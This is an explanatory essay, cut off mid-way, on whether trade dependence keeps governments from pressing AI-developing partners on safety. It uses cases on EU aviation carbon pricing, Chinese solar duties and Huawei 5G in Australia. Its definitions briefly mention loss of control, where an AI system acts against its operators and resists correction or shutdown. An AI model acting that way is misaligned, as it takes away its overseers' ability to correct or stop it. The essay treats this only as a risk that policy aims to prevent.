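# Do export markets keep governments from confronting a trading partner over AI safety?

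## How dependence on an export market could keep a government quiet

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and they are also the largest export markets for many other countries. This gives other governments a reason to be careful about criticising how American or Chinese companies build their AI systems, or passing laws those companies dislike. The American or Chinese government can respond by imposing tariffs or halting orders, and carmakers or farmers who have nothing to do with AI then bear the cost. Economists and political scientists have studied such pressure since the 1940s, mostly in connection with war, human rights and taxes, but how far it extends to AI safety remains an open question.

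AI safety here means preventing serious harm from capable AI systems. The harm may come from misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, or from loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. The main concern is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which come mainly from a handful of American and Chinese companies. Technology disputes over copyright, competition fines, taxes on online advertising or where an app stores its users' data fall outside this definition. They are still useful evidence, because the trade pressure works in much the same way and some of them are already over.

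Export dependence is how much a country's economy relies on sales to one partner. Measuring it requires two numbers, the partner's share of the country's exports and the country's total exports as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). One can be high while the other is low. If a country sends half its exports to one buyer, but its total exports equal only 10% of GDP, it has sales worth 5% of GDP at stake.

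### The steps of confrontation

Confrontation means any step that pressures a trading partner's government or firms to do something they don't want to do. These steps vary widely in what they require of the partner.

| Step | An AI example | What the partner stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A minister publicly calls a foreign company's new model unsafe | Some reputation |
| Law | All developers, foreign ones included, must test models before selling them | Compliance costs and delay for its firms |
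| Enforcement | A regulator fines a named foreign developer | Money, and a precedent for other regulators |
| Exclusion | A government bans a foreign developer's models | A market |
| Demand on the partner's government | A call for that government to limit what its developers may build | Control over its own policy in a strategic industry |

The ranking is based on how much the partner would give up, not on how much effort each action takes. A law can take years to write, and a prime minister can demand in one sentence that another government restrain its developers, but the partner would give up far more by meeting the demand.

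AI safety also pushes a worried government towards that most provocative step. A country can keep a dangerous toy away from its children by banning imports, but banning a model at the border won't protect it from an engineered pathogen or from a system that has escaped its developer's control abroad. Domestic laws help with some of the risk (a large market's rules may change what a developer does everywhere), but the rest depends on what happens inside the partner's territory.

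### From a tariff threat to silence

Suppose a government is considering a law that would require foreign developers to show that their models are safe before selling them. Its trade officials ask how the developers' home government might retaliate and which exports it would target. The exporters at risk soon find out and lobby hard, because they are few, each has a lot to lose, and they usually have an association that knows which ministry to approach. Nearly everyone would gain from safer AI, but each person's share of the gain is uncertain and hard to notice, and much of the benefit goes to foreigners, who can't vote in the country's elections. So the government softens or drops the law. If it does this because it expects retaliation, before anyone has made a threat, it is exercising anticipatory restraint.

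A government that depends on an export market may still confront its trading partner, for several reasons. A tariff also hurts the country that imposes it, since its importers pay the duty, and they can lobby against it. Exporters may find other buyers. And a government may care enough about AI safety to accept the loss of trade.

The classic account of why a big customer has power is Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which sets out a theory of trade as an instrument of power and compares it with German trading methods of the preceding years. Trade can strengthen a state directly by bringing in goods it needs for war, which Hirschman called the supply effect. It also gives a state power over its partners, because they gain from the exchange and would suffer if it stopped. Hirschman called this the influence effect. That power grows with the size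 of the partner's gain and the difficulty of selling elsewhere.

A large state seeking influence should therefore trade with small ones. Purchases that make up a third of a small country's exports may be a tiny share of the large country's imports, so the large country can stop buying with little harm to itself. Hirschman calculated indexes of how far the large trading nations had steered their trade towards smaller countries, and of how heavily countries' trade was concentrated on one or a few markets. He also saw that exporters who depend on a foreign market argue at home for friendly relations with it. The economist Barry Eichengreen, in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* (2026), recalls that Hirschman's book drew one brief summary in the *American Political Science Review* and was then largely forgotten until countries recently began using trade as a weapon again.

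The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye gave the idea its modern form in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They argued that trading partners depend on each other, and that the one that depends less gains power over the other. Interdependence is asymmetric when ending the relationship would hurt one side much less than the other. They also distinguished sensitivity, the damage a country suffers before it has had time to adjust, from vulnerability, the damage that remains after it has done what it can. Vulnerability matters more for bargaining. An exporter that loses a customer and finds another within a few months is sensitive but not very vulnerable.

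When trade dependence is asymmetric, the less dependent country could apply pressure, but it may not do so over AI because it has other uses for its leverage. A large importer may want lower duties on its own goods or support in a military dispute, and winning a concession on AI rules may mean giving up one of those.

### Section 301

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 gives the United States a standing legal tool for this sort of pressure. It lets the government investigate foreign practices it finds unfair and respond with tariffs. *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff, describes the procedure. Any interested person may petition the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which has 45 days to decide whether to investigate. USTR can also open a case on its own initiative. It must publish a notice,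 give the public a chance to comment and ask the foreign government for consultations. If the case involves no trade agreement, USTR must make a determination within 12 months of starting the investigation. Any tariffs end after four years unless someone requests their continuation and USTR reviews the case. A separate Congressional Research Service paper notes that Congress does not vote at any stage.

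The U.S. Code's *Enforcement of United States Rights Under Trade Agreements* (2024) gives USTR broad discretion. USTR must generally act if a foreign practice violates a trade agreement, or if it is "unjustifiable" (contrary to the international legal rights of the United States) and burdens American commerce. USTR may act if a practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens American commerce. A practice can be unreasonable without breaking any international rule, as long as USTR finds it "unfair and inequitable". Commerce includes services and transfers of information, which seems to cover access to an AI model over the internet.

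An AI safety law that treated all developers alike might well break no trade agreement and still qualify as unreasonable. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, reports that American trade officials have already noted that AI regulation could distort trade. Any resulting tariffs could fall on any goods, including wine, because the statute lets USTR choose sectors that had no part in the dispute. In mandatory cases, the retaliation must match the value of the burden on American commerce, but the subsection on discretionary cases contains no such limit.

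The US could more easily use Section 301 to retaliate against a law, a fine or a ban, which can burden American commerce, than against a critical speech or a plea to the US government to restrain its developers. Those hardly burden commerce, so the US would have to retaliate by other means. Trading partners may also challenge unilateral retaliation under Section 301 at the World Trade Organization, according to a Congressional Research Service paper on earlier cases.

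The United States has quickly expanded its use of the tool. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down President Donald Trump's tariffs under an emergency powers law, and in March USTR opened Section 301 cases covering dozens of economies. By July, according to the Congressional Research Service, it had put tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on economies that, in its view, fail to keep out goods made with forced labour. It had also put a 25% tariff, with exemptions, on Brazil after an investigation covering digital trade, electronic payments and ethanol. In November USTR (2026) found the practices of 14 economies unreasonable because of excess manufacturing capacity. Some of them were already among the 60 in the forced-labour case.

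The threat of tariffs is clearly real, and it gives a government a reason to keep quiet about AI. But a country that pays a tariff over forced labour whatever it does about AI gains less by keeping quiet.

A threat can also put pressure on a government even if no case is opened. On 24 July 2026, Trump announced an investigation of the European Union (EU) over fines on American technology companies, as CBS News reported in *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's list of investigations, updated more than three months later, includes no case on those fines.

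### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers show how the pieces fit together. A country has a GDP of 1,000 and exports worth 200 to a partner that leads in AI. The country is thinking of protesting about the partner's handling of AI safety. If the partner retaliates, those exports fall by 50. Exporters redirect 30 of the 50 to other buyers, which is trade diversion, so 20 in sales disappear. Half of that 20 is domestic value added; the other half would have gone on imported parts and materials that the exporters now do not buy. The loss is therefore

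(50 − 30) × 0.5 = 10, or 1% of GDP.

If officials put the chance of retaliation at 20%, the expected cost of protesting is 0.2 × 10 = 2.

Suppose safer conduct by the partner would be worth 50 to this country. A protest by one medium-sized government has perhaps a 1% chance of bringing it about, so protesting is worth 0.5, well below the cost of 2, and the government stays quiet. If a coalition has a 10% chance, joining it is worth 5, which is more than the cost, so the government has reason to speak up. The break-even point is a 4% chance of success, since 4% of 50 is 2.

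The lone protest may be worthwhile for the world even though it is a bad idea for the country making it. If ten countries would each gain 50 from safer AI, a 1% chance of success is worth 5 to them together, more than the expected cost of 2. But the protesting country bears that whole cost and counts only its own expected gain of 0.5, so each government would rather another one protested.

If exporters could not divert sales to other buyers, the loss would be 25 instead of 10. The expected cost would then rise to 5, and even the coalition would only break even.

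The example leaves out a lot. It treats the loss as a single sum, though a tariff can last for years and an exporter who finds new buyers may have to accept lower prices. It assumes a 20% chance of retaliation whether a country criticizes alone or in a coalition, but a partner may find it expensive to punish ten countries at once, or may single out the coalition's leader. It gives every unit of money equal political weight, though the exporters' 10 will probably matter more to a ministry than the public's 50. It also omits the partner's own losses from retaliation and the possibility that giving way once encourages further demands.

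The least certain number is the 50 assigned to the value of safer frontier AI to a country. Nobody knows the true value, and people who take the risk of catastrophe seriously would put it far higher. At 500, the lone protest is worth 5 and the government should speak up alone. A silent government may therefore fear tariffs or think the danger is modest, and its behaviour looks the same either way.

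### The regulator's own market as a source of power

The discussion so far has treated the government as a seller, but it also controls access to its own market, which gives it power over foreign firms. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named the best-known form of this power the Brussels effect, in which firms tend to follow EU rules worldwide because they want access to the EU market. In Bradford's account, this requires a large market, officials able and willing to enforce strict rules, and consumers who cannot move elsewhere to escape them. It must also be cheaper for firms to make one product for the whole world than a separate version for Europe. Where those conditions hold, a regulator can change how a foreign company behaves in its home country without asking that company's government for anything.

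It is disputed whether the Brussels effect, in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide, will extend to AI. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in a 2025 article for the University of Chicago's *ProMarket*, model regulation as a game played in turns. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, the government tightens enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and companies may eventually leave the market. Their example of the Brussels effect is Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after the EU required them. They think the effect is unlikely for AI in the short to medium term, and they point to Meta and Apple, which delayed or withheld AI products in Europe. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It reports that almost half of the companies that refer to the EU's AI Act when describing how they govern AI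 have no legal duty to comply with it. However, a company can cite the law in a disclosure without changing how it trains a frontier model.

The type of rule probably matters too. Rules about training and testing should have more effect outside Europe than rules about features, because a company can switch off a feature for European users more easily than it can train one model carefully for Europe and another carelessly for everyone else.

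Lancieri and colleagues add that the Brussels effect depends on the absence of strong counter-pressure from other countries. Without that pressure, a company has to weigh the cost of compliance against the loss of a market. If the company's home government threatens tariffs, the regulator's country could lose export sales too, and its exporters start to lobby their government. Small countries have little market power to begin with, since a developer that dislikes their rules can leave.

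### Other reasons for silence

A government may stay quiet about a partner's AI developers for reasons that have little to do with exports, such as security dependence, meaning reliance on the partner for military protection or intelligence. For many American allies, this is hard to separate from trade because the United States both defends them and is among their biggest customers. Looking at how allies treat China can partly separate the two. Germany, Australia and South Korea all sell a great deal to China but rely on the United States for defence. If exports keep governments quiet, these three should be careful about criticising China as well as the United States.

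Supply dependence is reliance on a partner for imports that are hard to replace. A country whose hospitals and banks run on American cloud services, or whose factories need Chinese rare earths, fears losing a supplier more than losing a customer. A steel mill that loses a customer can look for other buyers, but a ministry that has built its services on a frontier model may not find an equal substitute. Aaronson lists prodding other governments into changing their behaviour among the reasons governments restrict exports.

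Governments may also hope to build their own AI industry and see strict safety rules anywhere as a threat to it. Aaronson cites a survey in which 43 of 68 countries had an AI strategy, and reports that the Saudi government planned to invest $40 billion in AI developers at home and abroad. Aaronson adds that most countries have not gone as far as discriminating against foreign firms. Companies encourage governments in this hope, and Lancieri and colleagues say that Mistral, a French developer, partly succeeded in shaping EU regulation to suit its interests. The journal article behind their piece, Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes governments using AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to compete with one another while companies try to capture those rules. A government with this motive would probably be lax about AI safety at home too, and just as quiet towards countries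 that buy little from it.

Sincere disagreement about the risk could also keep a government quiet. Some officials doubt that loss of control of AI is a serious prospect, or think fraud and lost jobs deserve attention first. Others accept the danger but believe a protest would achieve nothing. Officials who doubt the danger should be as unconcerned in private as in public, and their view should not change if exports to the partner fall.

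In practice, these motives overlap. South Korea, for instance, sells to the United States, relies on it for defence and wants leading AI companies of its own. Finding a trade motive therefore does not rule out the others.

### Restraint that leaves no record

The hardest problem in studying this pressure is that researchers can't observe it when it succeeds. A government that gives way in advance publishes no law and provokes no threat, so no dispute arises. The disputes that newspapers report come disproportionately from governments that expected only mild retaliation or cared unusually strongly about the issue.

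In a hypothetical case, twenty governments want a strict AI law. Twelve of them depend heavily on the American market and drop the idea without saying so. The other eight go ahead, and the United States imposes tariffs on two, which keep their laws anyway. A researcher who collects disputes will find two cases of retaliation and no retreats, and may conclude that tariffs do not work, even though the prospect of tariffs stopped twelve of the twenty laws. A researcher can just as easily overestimate trade pressure by counting every silent government as intimidated, because in real cases nobody knows how many of them wanted a law in the first place.

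Official explanations are only partly reliable. Few ministers will admit that they gave up a safety rule to protect car exports, and some will blame foreign pressure for dropping a rule that their own industry wanted gone. Better evidence comes from what officials did before they knew the outcome, such as removing a clause from a published draft after a threat, or recording a trade ministry's objections to a bill in minutes. Another useful case is a government that confronted a small customer but not a large one over the same conduct, since it presumably saw the same risk in both cases.

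## Aircraft orders and the EU's carbon charge on foreign airlines, 2012

The trade pressure over the EU's attempt to charge foreign airlines for their carbon emissions has a fuller public record than most, because other countries retaliated after the EU had passed the law. The case also resembles AI safety in that the EU was using access to its airports to change what foreign companies did elsewhere. Most of the emissions from a flight between Beijing and Frankfurt, for example, occur outside Europe.

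### What the scheme required

The EU's Emissions Trading System (ETS) sets a falling limit on emissions from the industries it covers, and operators need an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU added aviation in 2008, and from January 2012 the system covered all flights into and out of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), whatever the airline's nationality. Foreign governments most disliked the requirement that airlines count emissions over the whole journey. *EU ETS update* (2013), a briefing by the law firm HFW, sets out their argument that every state has exclusive sovereignty over its own airspace, so the EU had no right to charge for fuel burned in other states' airspace. The European Court of Justice had already ruled the scheme legal in December 2011.

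Airlines did not have to hand over any allowances until April 2013, when those for 2012 fell due. Carriers that refused risked a penalty of €100 a tonne, according to TravelMole's *China bans airlines from joining EU emissions scheme* (2012), though the directive let foreign governments tax their own carriers instead.

The charge was small. According to a question-and-answer page on EUbusiness, airlines would get 85% of the allowances free in the first year and 82% after that, and the cost at the carbon prices of the time would be below €2 per passenger each way on a long-haul flight. RNZ's *EU ETS banned by China* (2012) gives a higher EU estimate of €2 to €12 per passenger, and the Chinese government's figure of €95 million ($124 million) a year for its whole airline industry.

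### China's ban and the held-back orders

The first reported retaliation came in June 2011, six months before the scheme began, when China blocked an order for 10 Airbus A380s that Hong Kong Airlines was about to announce. The order was worth $3.8 billion at list prices. The German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, cited in Eco-Business' *China holds up Airbus order on EU CO2 row*, reported that the two sides had planned to sign it during talks between the German and Chinese governments in Berlin. Airbus's chief executive, Tom Enders, had already warned the EU's climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, that it was "madness to risk retaliation" from countries as influential as China, according to CAPA's *Hong Kong Airlines' A380 order in doubt due to EU ETS dispute* (2011).

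On 6 February 2012 China barred its airlines from taking part in the scheme, or raising fares to pay for it, without government permission. CAPA's *China bans airlines from paying EU carbon tax* (2012) reported that China's aviation regulator argued the scheme violated international law. Airlines that obeyed the ban would face European penalties, perhaps even the loss of access to European airports. Beijing kept open the possibility of a settlement by offering to negotiate, according to DW's *Chinese refusal* (2012).

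In January, Hong Kong Airlines said it would go ahead with its A380 order after all, but by 1 March it was describing pressure from Beijing to cancel (Heßler, 2012, *Carbon trade war heats up*). Its president, Yang Jianhong, told a newspaper, "We cannot do something which is against our country's interest."

A week later Airbus said that orders for 45 aircraft, worth $12 billion at list prices, were at stake. According to Eco-Business' *Airbus says China blocking orders over EU scheme*, orders for 35 A330s were on hold because the Chinese government would not approve them, and orders for the other 10 aircraft, all A380s, were under threat. Eco-Business attributes the A330 orders to "Chinese airlines", while World of Aviation (2012) names Hong Kong Airlines as the buyer of all 45 jets. Louis Gallois, the head of Airbus's parent company EADS, said more cautiously that Chinese opposition could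 affect at least two dozen A330 sales.

The $12 billion overstates what Airbus stood to lose, since airlines usually negotiate large discounts from list prices and a delayed order may still go through. Even so, the figure is almost 100 times what China expected the charge to cost its airlines in a year. China also risked fairly little by making the threat, because its airlines could buy long-haul jets from Boeing, whose home government also opposed the charge. CAPA had reported in 2011 that Hong Kong Airlines was apparently also behind an order for 15 Boeing 747s.

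### The lobbying in Europe

Enders had written to the EU jointly with British Airways and other European airlines in 2011, according to TravelMole's *China blocks billion-dollar Airbus order in battle against EU carbon caps*. The airlines had their own reason to object, since they also had to pay the charge. Polek's *OEMs Join Airlines, Nations in Opposing ETS* (2012) reported that other aircraft manufacturers had joined them by March 2012. The companies took their case to the governments of France, Germany, Britain and Spain, where Airbus builds its aircraft. Threats of retaliation tend to mobilise companies like these that would bear most of the losses.

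Gallois complained that Airbus had become a "hostage" to the dispute. According to Space Daily, he also asked the EU to take account of the opposition of almost every country outside Europe and said EADS was pushing for a worldwide solution. Eight months later the EU suspended the charge, giving the hope of a worldwide solution as its official reason.

### The American law

The US Congress took a different route from China, passing the *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act of 2011* (2012), which became law on 27 November 2012. The bill's text in the Congressional Record (2012) requires the Secretary of Transportation to prohibit American airlines from taking part in the scheme if the Secretary finds this to be in the public interest, after weighing the effects on consumers, airlines and the environment, among other things. Despite the Act's title, the Secretary could therefore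 have legally left American airlines in the scheme.

### The suspension

According to IISD (2012), the governing council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, agreed on 9 November 2012 to set up a high-level group to advise on whether a global market-based measure for aviation emissions was feasible. Three days later Hedegaard announced that the EU would "stop the clock". The Commission called this a gesture of good faith in a statement republished by EuropaWire (2012). Airlines would not have to hand over allowances in April 2013 for flights between Europe and the rest of the world, though flights within Europe stayed in the system. If ICAO's assembly failed to reach a deal in autumn 2013, the charge would return automatically, as the Arab airlines' association, AACO, noted in *EU freezes the inclusion of flights to and from the EU* (2012).

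### Did the aircraft orders cause it?

Destination 2050, an alliance of European airlines, airports and aircraft makers, wrote to the Commission in *2026 EU ETS revision for aviation* (2026) that foreign retaliation had jeopardised billions of euros' worth of aircraft sales and, together with the American law, had led the EU to stop the clock. The alliance was lobbying against a new extension of the charge, so it had an interest in making retaliation look decisive. The American law can't have prompted Hedegaard's announcement, which came 15 days earlier, although the bill was already before Congress and may well have worried the Commission. In *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy*, Brazzola (2026), who has less of a stake, also attributes the decision to pressure, chiefly from China and the United States.

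The official explanation is partly credible. The EU had wanted a global measure for years and had legislated only after ICAO failed to produce one. Hedegaard argued in a statement carried by CAPA (2012) that other countries' dislike of the EU scheme was now pushing them to act through ICAO. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group that supported the scheme, had made much the same point in *Disappointing, short-sighted Senate bill could jeopardize international action on aviation pollution*, calling the scheme the only thing that had moved ICAO after 15 years of inaction. On this account, the EU did confront its partners, then dropped the confrontation in return for talks.

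But the EU received only a committee on 9 November, and in return it suspended a law already in force. It is hard to believe that it would have given up so much for so little if nobody had been threatening it.

It is still unclear which threat mattered. At least 26 countries objected to the scheme, but only China blocked aircraft orders. Even if China had not blocked any Airbus orders, the EU would still have had to fine Chinese airlines in April 2013 for obeying Chinese law, and perhaps ban them from its airports. European airlines would probably have lost their routes to China as a result. The same problem would have arisen on transatlantic routes if Washington had used its new powers. HFW notes that the pressure intensified as the April deadline approached, which is consistent with a government worried about enforcement.

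The timing doesn't show whether the aircraft orders made the EU back down. The EU kept the charge for 17 months after China blocked the A380 order, so the orders alone were evidently not enough to make it back down at once. But keeping the charge was easy while no payment was due. The debt crisis may also have given the EU a reason to back down. Euro-zone governments were looking to China for financial support when it announced its ban on airlines joining the scheme, according to Eco-Business' *China bans airlines from joining EU emissions scheme*.

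The held-back orders probably contributed to the EU's retreat by turning Airbus and the governments behind it against the scheme, but large countries' refusal to let their airlines comply probably mattered more. Export dependence therefore explains part of the retreat, but not why the EU had passed the law, defended it in court and brought it into force despite an explicit warning from its largest aircraft maker.

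### What ICAO agreed, and whether the charge returned

In 2016 ICAO agreed on the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Airlines in the scheme buy credits from climate projects elsewhere to offset emissions above a baseline, now set at 85% of the 2019 level. Participation is voluntary until the end of 2026 and becomes mandatory for most states in 2027. By January 2026, 130 countries had joined, including the United States, according to the American Action Forum.

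CORSIA is far weaker than the charge it replaced. If emissions were at their 2019 level, airlines would have to offset 15 of every 100 tonnes. That would cost $150 to $330 at the credit prices Brazzola gives, $10 to $22 a tonne. Under the ETS, which no longer gives airlines free allowances, the same 100 tonnes would cost €6,600 to €9,300. Brazzola adds that CORSIA covers only about 60% of international aviation emissions, because China, India, Brazil and Russia have stayed out.

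The EU has never restored its charge on long-haul flights and has kept renewing its one-year pause, which now runs until 31 December 2026. On 17 July 2026 the Commission concluded that CORSIA was still not strong enough, but it did not propose restoring the original scheme. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) describes a narrower plan to charge departing flights, from 2029, if their destination is within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt, the largest airport at the EU's geographical centre. The charge would cover flights to Istanbul, Dubai and North Africa, but not to the United States, China, India, Brazil or Japan.

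This boundary is better evidence about motives than the 2012 suspension, which treated all non-European countries alike. If the Commission were concerned only about weak coverage under CORSIA, flights to China, which has not joined the scheme, would be among the first to need a European charge. Brazzola reads the boundary as a cautious attempt to avoid the routes where a charge would cause the most geopolitical trouble. Aoife O'Leary of the campaign group Opportunity Green told GreenAir News that the Commission had "given in to bullies".

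Fear of losing aircraft orders in particular explains the map less well, because Dubai is home to Emirates, the A380's biggest customer. The Commission may also have wanted to reduce the advantage of nearby hubs. European airlines complain that passengers can avoid EU climate costs by changing planes in cities such as Istanbul, and a charge on flights to those hubs would make them harder to avoid.

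The US Department of Transportation told Reuters that it was "deeply concerned" about even the narrower plan, which exempts all flights to the United States, and ICAO also objected. In December 2026 Ireland, which was chairing the negotiations among member states, removed the extension for passenger airlines from its compromise draft after other governments opposed it, according to Business Quarter's *Europe considers narrower aviation carbon pricing reforms* (2026). There were reasons to oppose the plan besides retaliation. The war in Iran had roughly doubled the price of jet fuel, and easyJet and Ryanair no longer supported the wider charge they had once backed. The member states and the European Parliament have yet to agree on a final text.

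### Chinese solar panels, 2013

A few months after the EU suspended its carbon charge on intercontinental flights, its exporting states faced a similar choice over solar panels. A group of European manufacturers led by SolarWorld had complained that Chinese firms were selling panels in Europe at unfairly low prices, and in May 2013 the Commission proposed duties averaging about 47%. More than half of the 27 member states reportedly opposed them. Germany, by far the EU's largest exporter to China, led the opposition even though SolarWorld was German, and Chancellor Angela Merkel spoke out against lasting duties during Chinese premier Li Keqiang's visit to Berlin. The Commission went ahead in June with a provisional duty of 11.8%, due to rise to the full rate in August. The next day, China opened an investigation into European wine, which threatened France, a supporter of the duties, much more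 than Germany.

The two sides settled in July. Chinese firms that agreed to charge at least about €0.56 per watt could sell a limited quantity in Europe free of duty, while other Chinese firms had to pay the duties. China dropped the wine case in 2014, and the EU let the solar measures end in 2018. The Commission could impose provisional duties without the member states' approval, but a simple majority of them could have rejected the permanent duties due in December, so the Commission had a strong reason to compromise. Exports to China probably explain much of Germany's position, since its government was arguing against protection for a German manufacturer. But German installers also wanted cheap panels, and German companies sold silicon and machinery to the Chinese factories that made them.

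## Huawei's 5G equipment in Australia and Germany

From 2018, many governments had to decide whether the Chinese company Huawei could supply equipment for 5G mobile networks. They feared that the Chinese government could order Huawei to spy on a foreign network or shut it down, which Huawei said it would never do. Australia and Germany were both American allies with large sales to China. Australia excluded Huawei in 2018, before its operators had built their 5G networks, while Germany took until 2024 to reach a partial agreement with its operators.

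If export dependence had determined which country restricted Huawei's 5G equipment first, it would have been Germany. The rounded figures below come from national trade statistics and cover goods only.

| Decision | Share of goods exports going to China | Value of those exports as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Australia excludes Huawei, 2018 | about 34% | about 6% |
| Australia calls for a COVID-19 inquiry, 2020 (2019 figures) | about 38% | about 7% |
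| Germany debates a Huawei ban, 2019 | about 7% | just under 3% |
| Germany agrees a partial phase-out, 2024 | just under 6% | about 2% |

### Australia's exclusion of Huawei

Two Australian ministers announced the government's decision on 23 August 2018 in a press release, *Government Provides 5G Security Guidance to Australian Carriers* (Morrison and Fifield, 2018). It warned operators that they might fail in their legal duty to protect their networks if they used suppliers "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". The release named neither Huawei nor China, and the rule applied to all operators.

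The reasons were mostly technical. In older mobile networks, sensitive functions such as checking users' identities and routing calls run in a protected core, separate from the radios at the edge. A government could keep a risky supplier out of the core and still let it sell radios. In 5G, sensitive functions gradually move towards the edge, so keeping a supplier out of the core no longer protects them. Morrison and Fifield said the government had found no combination of technical controls that reduced the risk enough. Simeon Gilding, who had worked on the question at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, later wrote that the agency had tried to design such controls and failed.

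China's first response was mild. Its government urged Australia to "abandon political biases", according to TechCentral, a South African news site. In November 2018 it opened an anti-dumping investigation into Australian barley, and in early 2019 Australian coal faced long delays at some Chinese ports. Both may have been retaliation, but for about 20 months excluding Huawei did Australia little economic harm, and its goods exports to China rose by almost a fifth in 2019.

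### The call for a COVID-19 inquiry

On 19 April 2020 the Australian foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent international inquiry into the origin of COVID-19 and China's handling of the outbreak. Scott Morrison, by then prime minister, suggested giving international health investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. A week after Payne's call, the Chinese ambassador warned that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian beef and wine, and China's trade restrictions began in May.

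| Product | Restriction | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | Tariffs totalling 80.5% | May 2020 | August 2023 |
| Beef | Suspension of some abattoirs' import licences | May 2020 | December 2024 |
| Coal | Unannounced ban | October 2020 | Early 2023 |
| Lobster | Customs delays, then an unannounced ban | November 2020 | December 2024 |
| Wine | Tariffs, with final rates of 116.2% to 218.4% | November 2020 | March 2024 |

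The United States Studies Centre, a research institute at the University of Sydney, adds that China also restricted Australian timber on biosecurity grounds and banned cotton without announcing it. China never officially called these measures punishment. It accused barley and wine exporters of selling below cost, and abattoirs of breaking technical rules. It had similarly cited food safety when it obstructed Norwegian salmon a decade earlier.

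China's response to the inquiry is hard to separate from its response to the Huawei decision. The barley tariffs came a month after Payne's call for an inquiry, but China had opened the barley case 17 months before the call, and the legal deadline for a ruling was 19 May 2020. The call can't explain why the case existed or why it ended when it did, though it may have affected the verdict. In November 2020 the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances that included the Huawei decision, the inquiry, blocked Chinese investments and a law against foreign interference. Most likely, the call for an inquiry set off the restrictions, and the Huawei decision was one of several older complaints that made China willing to impose them. This explanation fits the restrictions on beef, coal, lobster and wine better than it fits the barley tariffs.

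The difference in China's response is surprising because the Huawei decision shut a leading Chinese company out of a market, while the call for an inquiry cost Chinese companies nothing. But in calling for the inquiry, Australia asked the Chinese government to let outsiders investigate its conduct when much of the world blamed it for the pandemic. A call for foreign inspectors to examine a country's AI laboratories would be more like the call for an inquiry than the Huawei decision.

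It probably also mattered that Australia spoke out early, when few other countries had. On 19 May 2020, the day the barley tariffs took effect, the World Health Assembly adopted a resolution calling for an impartial evaluation of the international response to COVID-19. More than 130 countries sponsored it, and China did not oppose it. The European Union had led the drafting and used milder language than Australia had, and its exporters did not face a comparable set of restrictions.

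### What the restrictions cost

Wickes, Adams and Brown (2021), in *Economic Coercion by China*, estimated that Australia lost A$6.6 billion in sales to China between July 2020 and February 2021, including A$3.0 billion in coal. Some of that loss may not have been punishment. Wickes and colleagues note that a trade deal with the United States had just committed China to buying far more American goods, including many that Australia also sells.

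The losses grew as the restrictions continued. Australia lost an estimated A$31 billion in sales to China in 2022, based on its shrinking share of Chinese imports. Exporters made up about A$20 billion of that, or almost two-thirds, in other countries, which left a net loss of very roughly A$11 billion.

The effect on the whole economy was much smaller. The Productivity Commission, an Australian government research body, calculated that the restrictions reduced GDP by 0.009% once exporters had found new buyers, according to Air Freight News' *China trade curbs had little effect on Australia GDP, study says*. That would be around A$200 million a year. This is far below A$11 billion partly because the larger figure measures sales, while GDP includes only the value that Australians add. Economic models of this kind also usually assume that workers and land can move to other uses, such as growing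 wheat instead of barley. The commission's figure therefore probably understates the disruption in the first year or two, and the sales figure overstates the lasting harm.

How well an industry coped depended more on demand from other countries than on how much it sold to China. Export Finance Australia's *Australia—Multilateralism supports exports, despite Chinese distortions* reports that China took more than half of Australia's exports of barley, wood and cotton between 2018 and 2020, but only 30% of its alcoholic drinks. Yet barley growers soon found buyers in Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Mexico, while winemakers struggled for years. Wine sales to China fell from more than A$1 billion a year to almost nothing. Barley varies little from one shipload to another, but a winery has to persuade foreign shoppers to choose its label, and no other country paid as well for expensive Australian reds.

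Coal exporters had the most money at stake but also a large world market. When China bought its coal elsewhere, other suppliers had less to sell to India, Japan and South Korea, so Australian mines sold more there. Lobster fishers had no large market outside China, which had taken 96% of their exports and bought about four-fifths of all the lobster traded internationally. After official sales to China stopped, exports to other places, chiefly Hong Kong, grew more than tenfold, and smugglers took much of the catch across the border by truck and speedboat. Log exporters faced a similar problem, since China buys about half the world's traded logs, but some of them chipped the wood and sold the chips to China.

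Australia was also lucky that barley growers had a record harvest in 2020 and that world prices for many commodities rose in 2021. The same restrictions would have hurt more in a weaker market.

China did not restrict iron ore, Australia's largest export. According to Tan's *China-Australia relations*, Australia's total exports to China fell only 2.16% in 2020, to A$145.2 billion. Iron ore had made up about two-fifths of Australia's goods exports to China in 2019, and its sales boomed in 2020. Chinese steel mills could not have replaced it, which shows that even in a very lopsided trade relationship, the stronger side can need something the weaker side sells.

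Australia did not withdraw its call for an inquiry or reverse the Huawei decision. The government elected in 2022 adopted a friendlier tone and suspended its complaints about barley and wine at the World Trade Organization while China reviewed the tariffs. In February 2025, less than two months after the lobster ban ended, the same government barred products made by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek from government devices. If China wanted Australia to change its policies, the trade restrictions failed. They may have worked as a warning to other countries, but that is much harder to measure.

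### Germany's delay

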